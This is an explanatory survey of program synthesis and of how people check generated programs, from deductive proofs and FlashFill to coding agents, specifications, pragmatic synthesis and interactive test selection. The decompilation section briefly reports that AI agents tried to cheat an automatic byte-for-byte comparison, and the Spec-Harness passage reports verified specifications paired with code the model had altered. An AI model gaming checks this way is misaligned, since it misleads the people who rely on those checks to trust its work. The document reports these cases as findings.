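# How people check and approve machine-generated programs, and what domain experts can contribute

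## What it means to approve a generated program

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a statement of what the program should do. The statement can be a logical formula, a few examples or a sentence of English. The tool that produces the code, called the synthesizer, can be a search algorithm or a language model. Compilers also turn descriptions into running code, but they apply fixed translation rules in a fixed order, whereas a synthesizer has to search for a way to do the task. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses this difference to distinguish the two, though the line is blurry.

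Once the synthesizer finishes, a person decides whether to keep the program it generated. That person may be a programmer or a domain expert, who knows the program's subject, such as tax law or laboratory data, but may not be able to program. The difficulty of the decision depends a good deal on what the user had to supply at the start, which has changed over the field's sixty years.

### From logical proofs to coding agents

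Deductive synthesis, the oldest method, requires the most work from the user at the start. The user writes a specification, a statement in formal logic of what the program should do. For a program that finds the larger of two numbers x and y, the specification could be that the result is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. A theorem prover then tries to prove that such a result exists for every x and y. The proof must be constructive, meaning that it gives a way to find the result. Here the proof has two cases, which become the two branches of the program: if x ≤ y, return y; otherwise, return x. Waldinger (2025) explains in *Automating the Derivation of Unification Algorithms* that larger programs are derived the same way. Case analysis in the proof becomes a conditional in the program, and mathematical induction becomes recursion, where a function calls itself.

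Researchers demonstrated simple programs of this kind in the 1960s, and NASA's Amphion system later used a theorem prover to construct software for the Cassini mission to Saturn. But Waldinger, who was publishing on the subject in 1969, grants that the method has had little impact on how people build software. Its users need not check the code against the specification, because the proof establishes that the two match, but they must get the specification right. Specialists disagree about how hard that is. Waldinger thinks it may be easier than writing the program, since a specification doesn't include how to compute the result. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in *Program Synthesis*, a survey of the field, report that in many cases it proved as complicated as writing the program. Both are probably right about different tasks. "The larger of two numbers" is easy to specify, but the specification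 for a payroll rule with forty exceptions must include all forty.

That burden pushed researchers toward inputs that are easier to provide. Solar-Lezama distinguishes programming by example, in which the user gives sample inputs with their desired outputs, from programming by demonstration, in which the user also gives a trace of how to get from one to the other. The best-known product is FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. A user types "Smith, J." next to "John Smith", and the tool works out a small program and fills in the rest of the column. But Gulwani and colleagues note that FlashFill's language may contain millions of programs that fit this single pair. One might take the last word as the surname and another the second word, and their results differ only for a name like "Mary Ann Jones", which becomes "Jones, M." or "Ann, M." The user therefore provides very little input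 but has a column of results to check, usually without seeing the program.

Language models let users ask for programs in ordinary language. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI model that could write a function from its docstring, the short description at the top of a function. The paper counted a function as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, small programs that each compare one output with the expected one. *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) reports that Codex solved about 47 of the 164 test problems at the first attempt, and that each problem had 7.7 tests on average. Those scores are long out of date. More importantly, the researchers had written the tests in advance, and an ordinary user has no such tests. Codex reached programmers through GitHub Copilot, an editor extension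 that suggested a line or a block at a time. The user supplied a comment or a half-written function and could read the suggested code before accepting it.

Coding agents are language models that plan, edit files, run commands and test with little human direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A user may supply a paragraph and get back a whole feature, along with tests that the agent also wrote. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the human as having moved from author to supervisor. In "vibe coding", where people accept code with little or no review, the human is closer to a consumer.

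### The intent gap

Lahiri illustrates what can go wrong with a very small request: given a list of integers, remove duplicates. Suppose the list is [1,2,3,2,4]. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives [1,2,3,4]. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and gives [1,3,4]. In Python, the two programs are a line each:

```python
def keep_one_copy(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

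def keep_only_singles(numbers):
    return [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
```

Both programs run, and neither has a bug in the ordinary sense. Someone tidying a list of customer numbers probably wants the first, while someone looking for invoice numbers entered only once wants the second. A language model will typically produce the first, and an expert programmer who reads the code carefully will find nothing wrong with it. The right choice depends on what the user needs, which isn't in the code and only the user can supply.

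The intent gap is the distance between what the user means and what the program does. It's as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it, both because models produce code faster than people can review it and because the code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, which makes its errors harder to spot than those in human-written code. The first point is hard to dispute, but Lahiri offers no measurement for the second.

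Gulwani and colleagues observe that users often do not imagine the full scope of their intent until they start working with a programmer or a synthesizer. The duplicates example assumes a user who already knows which list they want. But a person who asks for duplicates to be removed may never have thought about what should happen to the 2, and may decide only on seeing the two outputs side by side. Such a user is partly working out what they want while judging the output.

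### Validation and verification

Verification and validation are easy to confuse. Verification is checking that a program meets a given specification, while validation is checking that the program, or the specification itself, is what the user wants. A computer can do much of the verification, but for validation it has nothing to compare against unless someone has already written down correctly what the user wants.

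Even a mathematical proof only verifies that a program meets its specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list, with a specification that requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets that specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order, but the program is useless. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

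Amster and colleagues' benchmark uses 182 programs whose specifications do not match the request. The programs are written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and the collection's designers made sure that all of them pass it. The result therefore shows that a verifier cannot catch such mismatches, but not how often they occur. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives some idea of their frequency. Of 14,934 specifications that software tools had produced and a verifier had accepted, 25.7% either placed no condition on the output or came with code that the model had altered.

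Specifications that people write by hand can also be incomplete. To settle the duplicates request in favour of [1,3,4], Lahiri gives a two-part postcondition (a condition that the output must meet). Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. This excludes [1,2,3,4], but it accepts [4,3,1] and even [1,1,3,4], because neither part restricts the order of the result or how many times a number may appear in it. The user may not care about order, but someone has to notice that the postcondition leaves it open before anyone can decide whether it matters.

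### The range of specifications

A specification does not have to be a logical formula. Lahiri orders the options from partial to complete, and the person approving the specification has to do something different for each.

| Specification | In practice | What it rules out | What the approver must understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4] | Programs that get this input wrong | One input and its right output |
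| Runtime assertion | A line of code that checks each result as the program runs | Results that break the rule, on inputs the program actually meets | A general rule in programming notation, and what the rule leaves out |
| Logical contract | Conditions on inputs and outputs that a verifier proves for all cases | Any breach of the conditions, on every permitted input, before the program runs | Logical notation, which inputs the contract permits, and whether the conditions are enough |
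| Domain-specific language | A full description in a small formal language made for one subject, from which a tool generates the code | Any departure of the code from the description | The language, and the whole of the description |

Further down the table, the guarantees get stronger and the approver's job gets harder, though unevenly. Almost anyone who made the duplicates request can judge the test, but the contract is harder to judge because one character can reverse its meaning. Amster and colleagues show a Dafny contract that is meant to describe removing the front element of an array but describes removing the last. Its range of positions starts at 0 and stops one short of the end, when it should start at 1. The contract still has the correct form, and the verifier accepts it.

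Domain-specific languages may suit experts better than their place at the bottom of the table suggests, since their vocabulary can come from the experts' own subject. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate published prose standards for network data formats into a small language called 3D. A separate tool then compiles each description into C or Rust code with a proof of correctness. The system has covered 20 standard formats, and a person must still check whether each 3D description matches its standard.

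Lahiri argues that people should shift their attention from code to specifications. Verification tools have matured over decades but go mostly unused for lack of specifications to check code against, and language models can now write those too. Lahiri believes that if human review of code cannot keep up, specifications are the only scalable way left to check that code does what the user meant. Lahiri calls translating informal wishes into checkable specifications "intent formalization".

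Someone still has to approve the specifications, which is the proposal's weak point. Lahiri writes that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness, meaning the only source that can say whether it is right. A person who won't read code may not read contracts either. The proposal therefore depends on specifications being shorter than the code or closer to what the user already knows, which is clearly true of a test but much less true of a page of quantifiers. Lahiri's answer is to start with the specifications that take the least effort to check, which are tests aimed at the points where different models would write different programs from the same request. The supporting research comes largely from Lahiri's own group at Microsoft and, as Lahiri acknowledges, mostly concerns small, self-contained benchmark functions.

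### When something other than the user can judge

Some tasks come with their own oracle. The clearest recent case is decompilation, which means reconstructing a program's source code from the compiled program. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that in "matching" decompilation, the new source must compile into a file that is byte-for-byte identical to the original. An agent can run that comparison repeatedly for hours without a human grading its work.

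One project that began without such a check shows the difference it makes. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. For the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which launched, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but it was wrong throughout. Agents had used incorrect data types, invented logic in some places and removed it in others. The team had never defined "correctness", and the reviewing agent tended to accept whatever justification the writing agents had left in their comments.

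The team then added an automatic pass-or-fail comparison with the original. The agents at first tried to cheat it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. The project has since reached 99% of the game's functions, with 83% matching byte for byte. A function that doesn't match may still behave correctly, so the check is stricter than it needs to be. TechSpot points out that the same approach works wherever old and new outputs can be compared, as with a bank's overnight processing jobs.

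All of these tasks have an oracle because someone decided long ago what the program should do, and a working copy exists. New software has no working copy to check against, so the user is usually the only oracle. A model that performs very well on tasks with known answers has not shown that it can guess what a particular person meant.

An oracle for behaviour also doesn't cover everything that people want from code. Sarkar and colleagues noted that unit tests don't check whether code is readable and complete. A program can give the right outputs and still be hard to maintain, unsafe, or wrong for the setting where it has to run. Heumann's agents, for example, replaced a direct memory access with a table lookup that took orders of magnitude more computation. The team had also wanted security fixes and a game that would run on other systems, but it put off portability and modernization to concentrate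 on the original behaviour. A byte-for-byte check would count a repaired security hole as a failure, so someone who knows the setting as well as the code has to decide whether such a change is an improvement.

### Two ways to get approval wrong

People can rely on generated programs too much or too little. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong. Sarkar and colleagues describe it as making optimistic assumptions about a model's output that lead to harm, such as assuming that generated code has no security holes. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. It tends to cause less alarm because nothing breaks, but the user loses a good program and may spend time writing a worse one.

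Over-reliance and under-reliance trade off, so any aid to approval has to be judged on both. A warning label that makes people suspicious of every program will reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, without helping them tell good programs from bad. The label would look successful in an experiment that showed participants only faulty programs, because such an experiment can't measure under-reliance.

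## How users tell a synthesizer what they want

Most users find it easiest to give an example of the result they want. Examples require no programming knowledge, but they leave a lot of the program's intended behavior unspecified, and much of the research on stating intent tries to compensate for this. Some tools also accept comments on a draft program, or a demonstration that an expert narrates while doing the task.

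### Keeping every program that fits

Excel's FlashFill writes its programs in a small domain-specific language for rearranging text, which *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) describes. A program joins pieces of text, each of which is either fixed text or a stretch copied from an input cell. To find where a stretch begins and ends, the program can count characters or look for a pattern, such as a digit followed by a punctuation mark. It can also apply different rules to different kinds of row.

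The tool finds the programs in this language that reproduce the user's examples, ranks them, and runs the top-ranked one on the remaining rows. If the user corrects a row, the tool adds the correction to the examples and searches again. As many as 10^50 programs can fit the examples, which is too many to list, so the tool stores the options for each piece of the output separately. If there are three ways to produce the first piece and three ways to produce the second, it stores six options to represent nine programs.

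Le and colleagues give a task with two examples: `323-708-7700` should become `(323) 708-7700`, and `555.988.0139` should become `(555) 988.0139`. Each output has the area code in brackets, a space, and the rest of the number. Here are some rules that fit both examples, with what each would produce from a number that starts with a country code.

| Piece | Rule | Result for `1-323-708-7700` |
|---|---|---|
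| Area code | The first three characters | `1-3` |
| Area code | The first run of digits | `1` |
| Area code | Everything before the first punctuation mark | `1` |
| Rest | Everything from the fifth character on | `3-708-7700` |
| Rest | The last eight characters | `708-7700` |
| Rest | Everything after the first punctuation mark | `323-708-7700` |

Any area-code rule can be combined with any rule for the rest of the number, which makes nine programs. All nine fit both examples but give six different results for the new number, none of which is `(323) 708-7700`. A program that takes the first run of exactly three digits and the last eight characters would work and also fits both examples, but the examples give no reason to prefer it. The second example helps a little by ruling out "everything before the first hyphen".

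The synthesizer therefore chooses by its ranking, which reflects the designers' judgment about what users usually want. Le and colleagues think that ranking helps a lot but doesn't solve the problem. The user can look over the results and correct a bad row in a small spreadsheet, but this becomes tedious or impossible in a large one. They quote John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks, warning that many users will look at a few filled cells and "just assume that it worked".

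### The examples people choose

An example with a country code would have exposed the problem, but the user has to think of it. *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?* (Hocquette, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people come up with sufficient examples without guidance. The researchers recruited 39 participants, 25 with a computer science background and 14 without. Each participant read descriptions of six simple tasks on lists of numbers and wrote up to ten examples per task to teach it to a computer. Participants saw no synthesizer output while writing the examples.

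The researchers gave each person's examples to five synthesizers and tested the resulting programs on 2,000 new cases, where guessing would score 50%. They report the score of whichever synthesizer did best. For comparison, a researcher who knew how the synthesizers worked wrote one set of examples for each task.

| Task | No computer science background | Computer science background | Expert's examples |
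|---|---|---|---|
| Return the last item | 89% | 93% | 100% |
| Count the items | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Add a number at the end | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Return the largest item | 96% | 79% | 100% |
| Drop the first *k* items | 92% | 66% | 100% |
| Say whether the list is in ascending order | 85% | 74% | 100% |

The average was 66%, but most sets of examples led either to a perfect program or to one no better than guessing, so many people's examples failed outright. The differences between the two groups of participants were not statistically significant, so programming knowledge gave no visible advantage.

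Some participants misread the task. For "drop the first *k* items", one wrote examples that kept the first *k* items, and another removed the number *k* wherever it appeared in the list. When Hocquette and colleagues excluded the incorrect examples, the score on that task rose to 99% for people without a computer science background but only to 69% for the others. Most of the other scores barely changed, so mistakes explain only part of the shortfall.

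The correct examples were often too simple. People wrote more examples than the expert did, almost seven against three for "return the largest item", but their lists were shorter. One participant taught "return the last item" with two lists of four items, and a synthesizer learned to return the fourth item. The expert used a single list of six. In that synthesizer's language, "return the sixth item" is a longer program than "return the last item", so the simpler program was also the right one.

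Participants also favoured small numbers, which made accidental patterns more likely. One participant gave [1,3,6,9,14,18], [1,2,3,4,5] and [0,1] as lists in ascending order and [3,1,12,2,7] as one that wasn't. From these examples, a synthesizer produced a program that treats a list as ascending if its first number is less than 2.

With only two examples per task, randomly generated examples worked better than those from either group. With full sets, the only significant difference was between one type of random example and the computer science group's examples. Hocquette and colleagues conclude that synthesizers do better with random examples than with human ones, which goes somewhat further than these tests support.

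The preference for short lists and small numbers describes how people write examples, while the accuracies also depend on the five synthesizers. Four used older search or statistical methods, and the fifth was a small language model from 2024. Most people would guess "the last item" from two example lists of four items, and a strong current model may well do the same. The participants may have written examples that would be enough for a human reader. Hocquette and colleagues also point out that real users can usually see a result and respond to it, which the participants in this study could not do.

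### Keeping or banning parts of a program

A user who can read code may see what is wrong with a program and still struggle to express it as an example. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) illustrates this with a user who wants the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string. From one example, the synthesizer proposes a program that returns the last two letters. The user adds a second example, and the next program returns the second and third letters. After a third example, the program splits the string into pairs, which is a good start, but then returns the pair that comes first in the alphabet. To remove that last step, the user has to invent a string whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet.

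Peleg and colleagues' tool lets the user comment on the program itself. The user can ban or require a call or a sequence of calls, or fix the opening steps so that every later program starts with them. Here the user could keep the split into pairs and ban the alphabetical step. The tool also shows the value each step produces, which helps users understand unfamiliar calls.

Users cannot give some of these instructions through examples, because an example can only distinguish between programs that produce different outputs. Reversing a list twice leaves it unchanged, so any correct program on lists has an equally correct variant that also reverses the list twice. A user can therefore exclude `reverse` immediately by banning it, but not by adding examples.

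The researchers tested this in a controlled study with 32 developers, half from industry and half students. Only eight had used Scala, the programming language in the study. One group could respond only with examples, a second could only comment on parts of the program, and a third could do both. The table gives the median time per round and the median number of rounds.

| Task | Examples only | Parts only | Both |
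|---|---|---|---|
| Build a histogram | 132 s, 2 rounds | 60 s, 8 rounds | 96 s, 7.5 rounds |
| Count non-empty lines | 168 s, 2 rounds | 61 s, 9.5 rounds | 66 s, 8 rounds |
| Find the most frequent word | 71 s, 4 rounds | 50 s, 15 rounds | 54 s, 8 rounds |

Commenting on parts of a program made each round faster, but people needed more rounds, and the total time did not differ significantly between groups. People still preferred commenting on parts. Those who could also give examples commented on parts about 66% of the time. The examples-only group was annoyed that they couldn't ban a call, and one person complained that "it insists on using take(5) no matter what I do".

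The examples-only group ended with a correct program most often, in 28 of 33 sessions, compared with 18 of 27 for the parts-only group and 24 of 32 for the group with both, counting abandoned sessions as failures. The groups are small, so these differences could be partly chance, but Peleg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Each new example also let users see the program run on another case, while the parts-only group saw it run only on the original example. Examples therefore serve as small tests as well as instructions, and users who stop writing them see the program tested on fewer cases.

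The examples-only group's programs had a different weakness. In two of the three tasks, most or all of these users accepted a program with a useless call, such as one that converts a map into a map. The program gives the right answers, but the next reader may wonder what the call is for.

### Working out why the user chose an example

Users who can't read code can't usefully comment on it, but a synthesizer can also learn from which examples they choose. Suppose someone wants a regular expression, a compact pattern that matches some strings and not others, and gives `123-7890` as a string it should match. A pattern that matches every string would fit this example, but *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who wanted to match everything would be unlikely to choose a string that looks like a phone number.

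Synthesizers that use this kind of inference are called pragmatic, after the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners work out more than the words literally say. The mathematics comes from a model of human conversation, with the user as the speaker and the synthesizer as the listener. Let M(u,w) be 1 if program w fits example u and 0 if it doesn't. If all programs are equally likely at the start, the model has three steps:

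```
Literal listener:    L0(w|u) = M(u,w)  / sum of M(u,w')  over all programs w'
Speaker:             S1(u|w) = L0(w|u) / sum of L0(w|u') over all examples u'
Pragmatic listener:  L1(w|u) = S1(u|w) / sum of S1(u|w') over all programs w'
```

The literal listener treats every program that fits the user's examples as equally likely. The speaker models a helpful user, who tends to choose examples that would lead the literal listener to the right program. The pragmatic listener then infers which program such a user probably had in mind.

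In an example with three patterns, `0+` matches one or more zeros, `0+1*` matches one or more zeros followed by any number of ones (possibly none), and `[01]*` matches any string of zeros and ones. The user can offer `00`, which fits all three patterns, `01`, which fits the last two, or `10`, which fits only the last. For each string, the literal listener divides the probability equally among the patterns that fit.

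| L0 | `0+` | `0+1*` | `[01]*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `00` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| `01` | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| `10` | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the speaker, divide each column by its total. The totals are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6.

| S1 | `0+` | `0+1*` | `[01]*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `00` | 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| `01` | 0 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| `10` | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

A user who wants `0+` can only give `00` as an example, while a user who wants `[01]*` would most likely give `10`, since no other pattern matches it. Dividing each row by its total gives the pragmatic listener.

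| L1 | `0+` | `0+1*` | `[01]*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `00` | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| `01` | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| `10` | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Given `00`, the literal listener can only pick at random, but the pragmatic one picks `0+`. The pragmatic listener's accuracy depends on how well it models the user, so if the user wanted `[01]*` and typed `00` without much thought, it will guess wrong and the user will have to add another string.

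*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020) introduced the approach and tested it on coloured grid patterns with 55 people, seven of whom the researchers excluded because they failed a quiz on the instructions. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) applied it to regular expressions, with 30 participants and 350 patterns for strings of zeros and ones. Each participant tried to communicate target patterns to two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, without knowing which was which. Half the participants could give only positive examples, which are strings the pattern should match. They succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic robot and 29 of 60 with the literal one.

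The others could also give negative examples, strings that the pattern should not match, and their success rates no longer differed much between the two robots (98% and 97%). Across the whole study, the pragmatic robot still needed fewer examples, a median of two per task compared with five for the literal robot, and 26 of the 30 participants preferred the pragmatic one. People said that negative examples took more thought. Five participants blamed themselves when the literal robot failed to guess a pattern, though all five got the same pattern across to the pragmatic robot.

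Exact pragmatic inference is slow. The number of steps grows with the number of possible examples and with the square of the number of programs, so ten times as many programs take a hundred times as long. Pu and colleagues avoid most of this computation by running the inference in advance on simulated conversations and condensing the results into one fixed ranking of all programs. When a real user gives examples, the tool discards the programs that don't fit and returns the highest-ranked one left, much as FlashFill does. FlashFill-style rankings usually come from hand-written rules, such as a penalty for programs that use constants, while this one comes from the model of the user.

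They prove that a fixed ranking is exact when the user gives a single example. In the table above, the speaker step divides each pattern's column by a fixed total, and the last step rescales a whole row, which can't change the order within it. So patterns with smaller column totals always come first, whichever string the user gives. Here the order is `0+`, then `0+1*`, then `[01]*`. With several examples, the order can depend on which ones the user gave, so a fixed ranking becomes an approximation.

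Eight people tried this faster tool on a set of 3,500 regular expressions and successfully communicated their pattern in 93.75% of attempts, compared with 65.63% with a literal tool. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, extended this work to patterns modelled on those that people ask about on programming forums. They trained one small neural network to choose informative examples and another to guess patterns from them. In a trial with 11 people, their synthesizer found the right pattern within ten examples 66.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a version trained on random examples. It did about as well as a version trained on 400 sets of human-written examples, though it used none in its own training.

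People in these trials taught a machine successfully with very few examples, which seems to contradict Hocquette and colleagues. But participants saw the tool's current guess after every example and could respond to it, and the first two regular-expression trials also used a limited list of patterns. The literal tools in those two trials were weak baselines because they chose at random among the patterns that fit. A good hand-written ranking might have closed part of the gap.

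The participants also had the target pattern in front of them, and a session succeeded when the tool returned it. This advantage over ordinary users matters more for approval, because someone who can't write a regular expression has no such target and must decide some other way whether the tool's guess is right.

### Refining a program over several rounds

People rarely get what they want from a single set of examples, so Le and colleagues designed their synthesizers around repeated exchanges with the user, in three ways.

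The first is incremental search. After each new example, the synthesizer searches only the programs that fitted the earlier ones instead of starting again. The user still has to provide the same information but waits less. Le and colleagues say that waits of more than a second or two per round frustrate people. On 108 FlashFill tasks, the search ran 1.42 times as fast on average. The gains were smaller for FlashExtract, a related tool that pulls structured data out of text files, and about one task in eight ran more than 10% slower.

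Users have to provide different information when they solve a task in steps. Suppose some phone numbers in a column lack an area code, so `555-0175` should become `(033) 555-0175`, while `033 555 6694` should become `(033) 555-6694`. From these examples alone, the tool can't tell whether to copy the `033` in the second output from the input or add it as fixed text to every such row. The user can resolve this by first giving examples of which rows belong together, and then showing what to do with each group.

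Le and colleagues tested whether it helps to work on one field at a time by simulating users who extracted data from 100 text files. In one version, the simulated user worked on all the fields at once. In the other, the user finished each field, such as a customer's name, before starting the next. Working field by field took fewer corrections in more than half of the tasks that needed more than one example, because later work did not change the fields that were already finished.

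In refinement by feedback, the tool asks the user questions that distinguish between the programs that still fit what the user has provided. Of 457 text tasks, only two ended with a wrong program. On 77 tasks that involved splitting log files into fields, the best mix of questions and examples reduced the average number of inputs from 8.81 to 6.90.

The users in both tests were also simulated. They always noticed the first wrong result and answered every question correctly, so the figures measure how much input a perfectly attentive person would have to supply. Walkenbach, however, was worried about people who only glance at a few cells.

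## How a tool chooses which tests to ask the user about

Some tools choose which cases the user should check, so the user doesn't have to look for errors alone. Such a tool generates several candidate programs that fit the request, then looks for a distinguishing input, which is one where at least two candidates give different outputs. It asks the user for the right output for that input and discards every candidate that gives a different one. It repeats this until the remaining candidates behave alike.

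*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) traces the loop to oracle-guided synthesis, particularly work by Solar-Lezama in 2008 and by Jha and colleagues in 2010. In those systems, an automatic checker answered the questions. Programming by example had a person answer instead, and Mayer and colleagues added such questions to FlashFill in 2015. PICK applies the same idea to formal rules.

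Le and colleagues let the tool ask not only about outputs but also whether the program should use a particular input column or return a certain type of data.

### Splitting the candidates

Suppose a shop owner wants a program that gives a discount on "orders over $100". The request doesn't specify whether an order of exactly $100 qualifies, or whether shipping or sales tax counts towards the total. Each of these three questions has two possible answers, so there are eight candidate programs, and the tool can ask the owner about any order.

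| Order | Candidates that give the discount | Candidates that don't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 of goods, no shipping or tax | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| $90 of goods, $6 shipping, $6 tax | 2 | 6 | 1/3 |
| $200 of goods, no shipping or tax | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one. Asking about the $100 order removes four candidates whatever the owner answers. Asking about the $90 order removes six if the answer is yes but only two if it is no, and asking about the $200 order removes none. TiCoder, a tool for Python programmers, uses this formula. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues built and tested the tool in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024).

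After the $100 order, the tool could ask about $95 of goods with $10 shipping, and then $95 of goods with $10 tax. Each of the three questions halves the candidates, from eight to four to two to one. If the tool started with the $90 order instead, and all eight candidates were equally likely, it would need 3.25 questions on average and four at worst. The lopsided first question therefore adds only a quarter of a question on average, while a question with a score of 0 adds a full one because it rules out no candidates.

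Halving can narrow a million candidate programs to one in 20 even splits. But *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) reports that up to 10^20 programs in a typical data-transformation language can fit a single example. Narrowing that many to one would take 67 yes-or-no questions, more than most users would answer about a spreadsheet column. Practical tools therefore take into account that some programs are much likelier than others, and ask questions with more than two possible answers.

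### Questions with several possible outputs

Tiwari and colleagues score a question by its entropy, which measures how uncertain the tool is about the answer:

```
entropy = sum of p × log2(1/p) over all possible outputs
```

Here p is the probability of an output, which is the sum of the probabilities of the candidates that produce it. Suppose eight equally likely candidates produce three different outputs, in groups of 4, 2 and 2. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits the candidates 4/4 yields 1 bit, a 2/6 split yields about 0.81 bits, and an 8/0 split yields 0.

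It takes 3 bits to identify one of eight equally likely candidates. The answer to the 4/2/2 question provides 1.5 bits on average, which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The expected uncertainty about the program after a question is always the current uncertainty minus the entropy of the question's answer, so the best next question is the one whose answer the tool is least able to predict.

The procedure can't list every program, so it samples some and gives each a probability. It then computes the entropy of each possible question, asks the user the one with the highest entropy, and samples again from the programs that fit the answer. It chooses one question at a time because finding the shortest overall plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

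The tool also needs a rule for when to stop asking. If it stops too early, the user gets a wrong program, and if it stops too late, the user answers questions about a program that was already right. Tiwari and colleagues treat both as errors and look for a compromise between them.

Other tools choose the question that leaves the fewest candidates in the worst case. A question that splits eight candidates into groups of 5, 1, 1 and 1 has an entropy of about 1.55 bits, slightly more than one that splits them into groups of 4, 2 and 2, but a worst-case rule prefers the second question because it leaves at most four candidates instead of five. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) compared a worst-case rule with random questions and a rule based on expected values, and found that the worst-case rule gave the best trade-off between rounds of questions and computing time.

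The rule a tool uses to choose questions seems to affect the user's effort more than the result. In Chan and Cotterell's tests, each question chosen by the entropy rule was guaranteed to yield between 0.70 and 0.99 bits of information, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 bits for questions chosen at random or for diversity. The entropy rule finished in the fewest rounds, but its final programs were correct about as often as those from the other rules.

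### Asking about parts of a program

Some users can read code but don't know enough about their data to write it. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Synthesizing Queries via Interactive Sketching*, built a tool called ISQL for data scientists who know SQL, the standard database language, but have never seen the database in front of them. The user writes a sketch, which is a program with holes in it. A slightly simplified sketch for finding authors who published in 1948 would be:

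```
SELECT ??name
FROM   ??table
WHERE  ??year = 1948
```

The user adds hints about what the missing parts should contain, such as a name column that includes "Church" somewhere and years between 1900 and 2020. ISQL treats the hints as evidence, so a program that breaks one becomes less likely but stays possible.

The tool then proposes a way to fill one hole, for example by taking the names from a table called `authors`. It shows the first few rows of that table, and the user accepts or rejects the proposal. Each question has a score of 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the right program includes the proposed part. This score is the share of the remaining possibilities that the answer should remove on average, and it is highest when p is 1/2. If the original sketch is sound and the user answers every question correctly, the process will reach the right program.

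Ten people answered the tool's nine questions about one query. They got 93% of the answers right, and seven people got all nine right. However, "accept" was the correct response to seven of the nine questions, so someone who accepted everything would have scored 78%. In a separate trial, five people wrote sketches for five queries, and 80% of the sketches worked. The rest failed because the writer left out a hint for one of the columns.

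The hints also meant that ISQL asked far fewer questions. It needed fewer than 30 with hints in all but one of its test queries, but without them it ran out of time or reached the 50-question limit on 27 of 40.

### TiCoder step by step

Earlier systems could use a constraint solver to calculate an input on which two programs differ, but this isn't practical for a general-purpose language like Python. TiCoder instead has a language model write tests, then runs them to see which ones some candidate programs pass and others fail.

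1. The programmer describes a function in English.
2. The model writes a set of candidate functions and a set of tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass.
4. It shows the programmer the test with the most even split.
5. The programmer answers that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the function has no defined result for that input. In one version of the tool, the programmer supplies the correct output instead.
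6. TiCoder removes the candidates that contradict the answer and picks another test.
7. At the end it returns the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining candidates.

Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. In the first test, the result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] is [2,3], and the user approves it. In the second, the result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] is [2,2]. By rejecting it, the user tells the tool that a shared number should appear only once, a requirement that was not in the request. The programmer can keep the approved tests and run them again whenever the code changes.

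The scoring formula sometimes picks a useless question. On one task, the top-ranked test called the function with an empty list. Of 80 distinct candidates, 8 passed the test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. TiCoder leaves crashes out of the calculation, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73. But the reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the correct answer was "undefined" and TiCoder could not remove any candidates.

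### How programmers did with TiCoder

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 programmers from Microsoft and academia. Lahiri calls them professional developers, though more than half were PhD students. Each person did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. The tasks were to recognize two lowercase words joined by an underscore, find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and find the largest product of a run of increasing numbers.

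Every task came with five suggestions: four faulty programs from GPT-3.5 and one correct reference program. Participants could run the code but not edit it, and had to say which suggestion, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five. The other two first asked the participant about two tests, then removed the suggestions that contradicted the answers. Correct answers left three or four suggestions.

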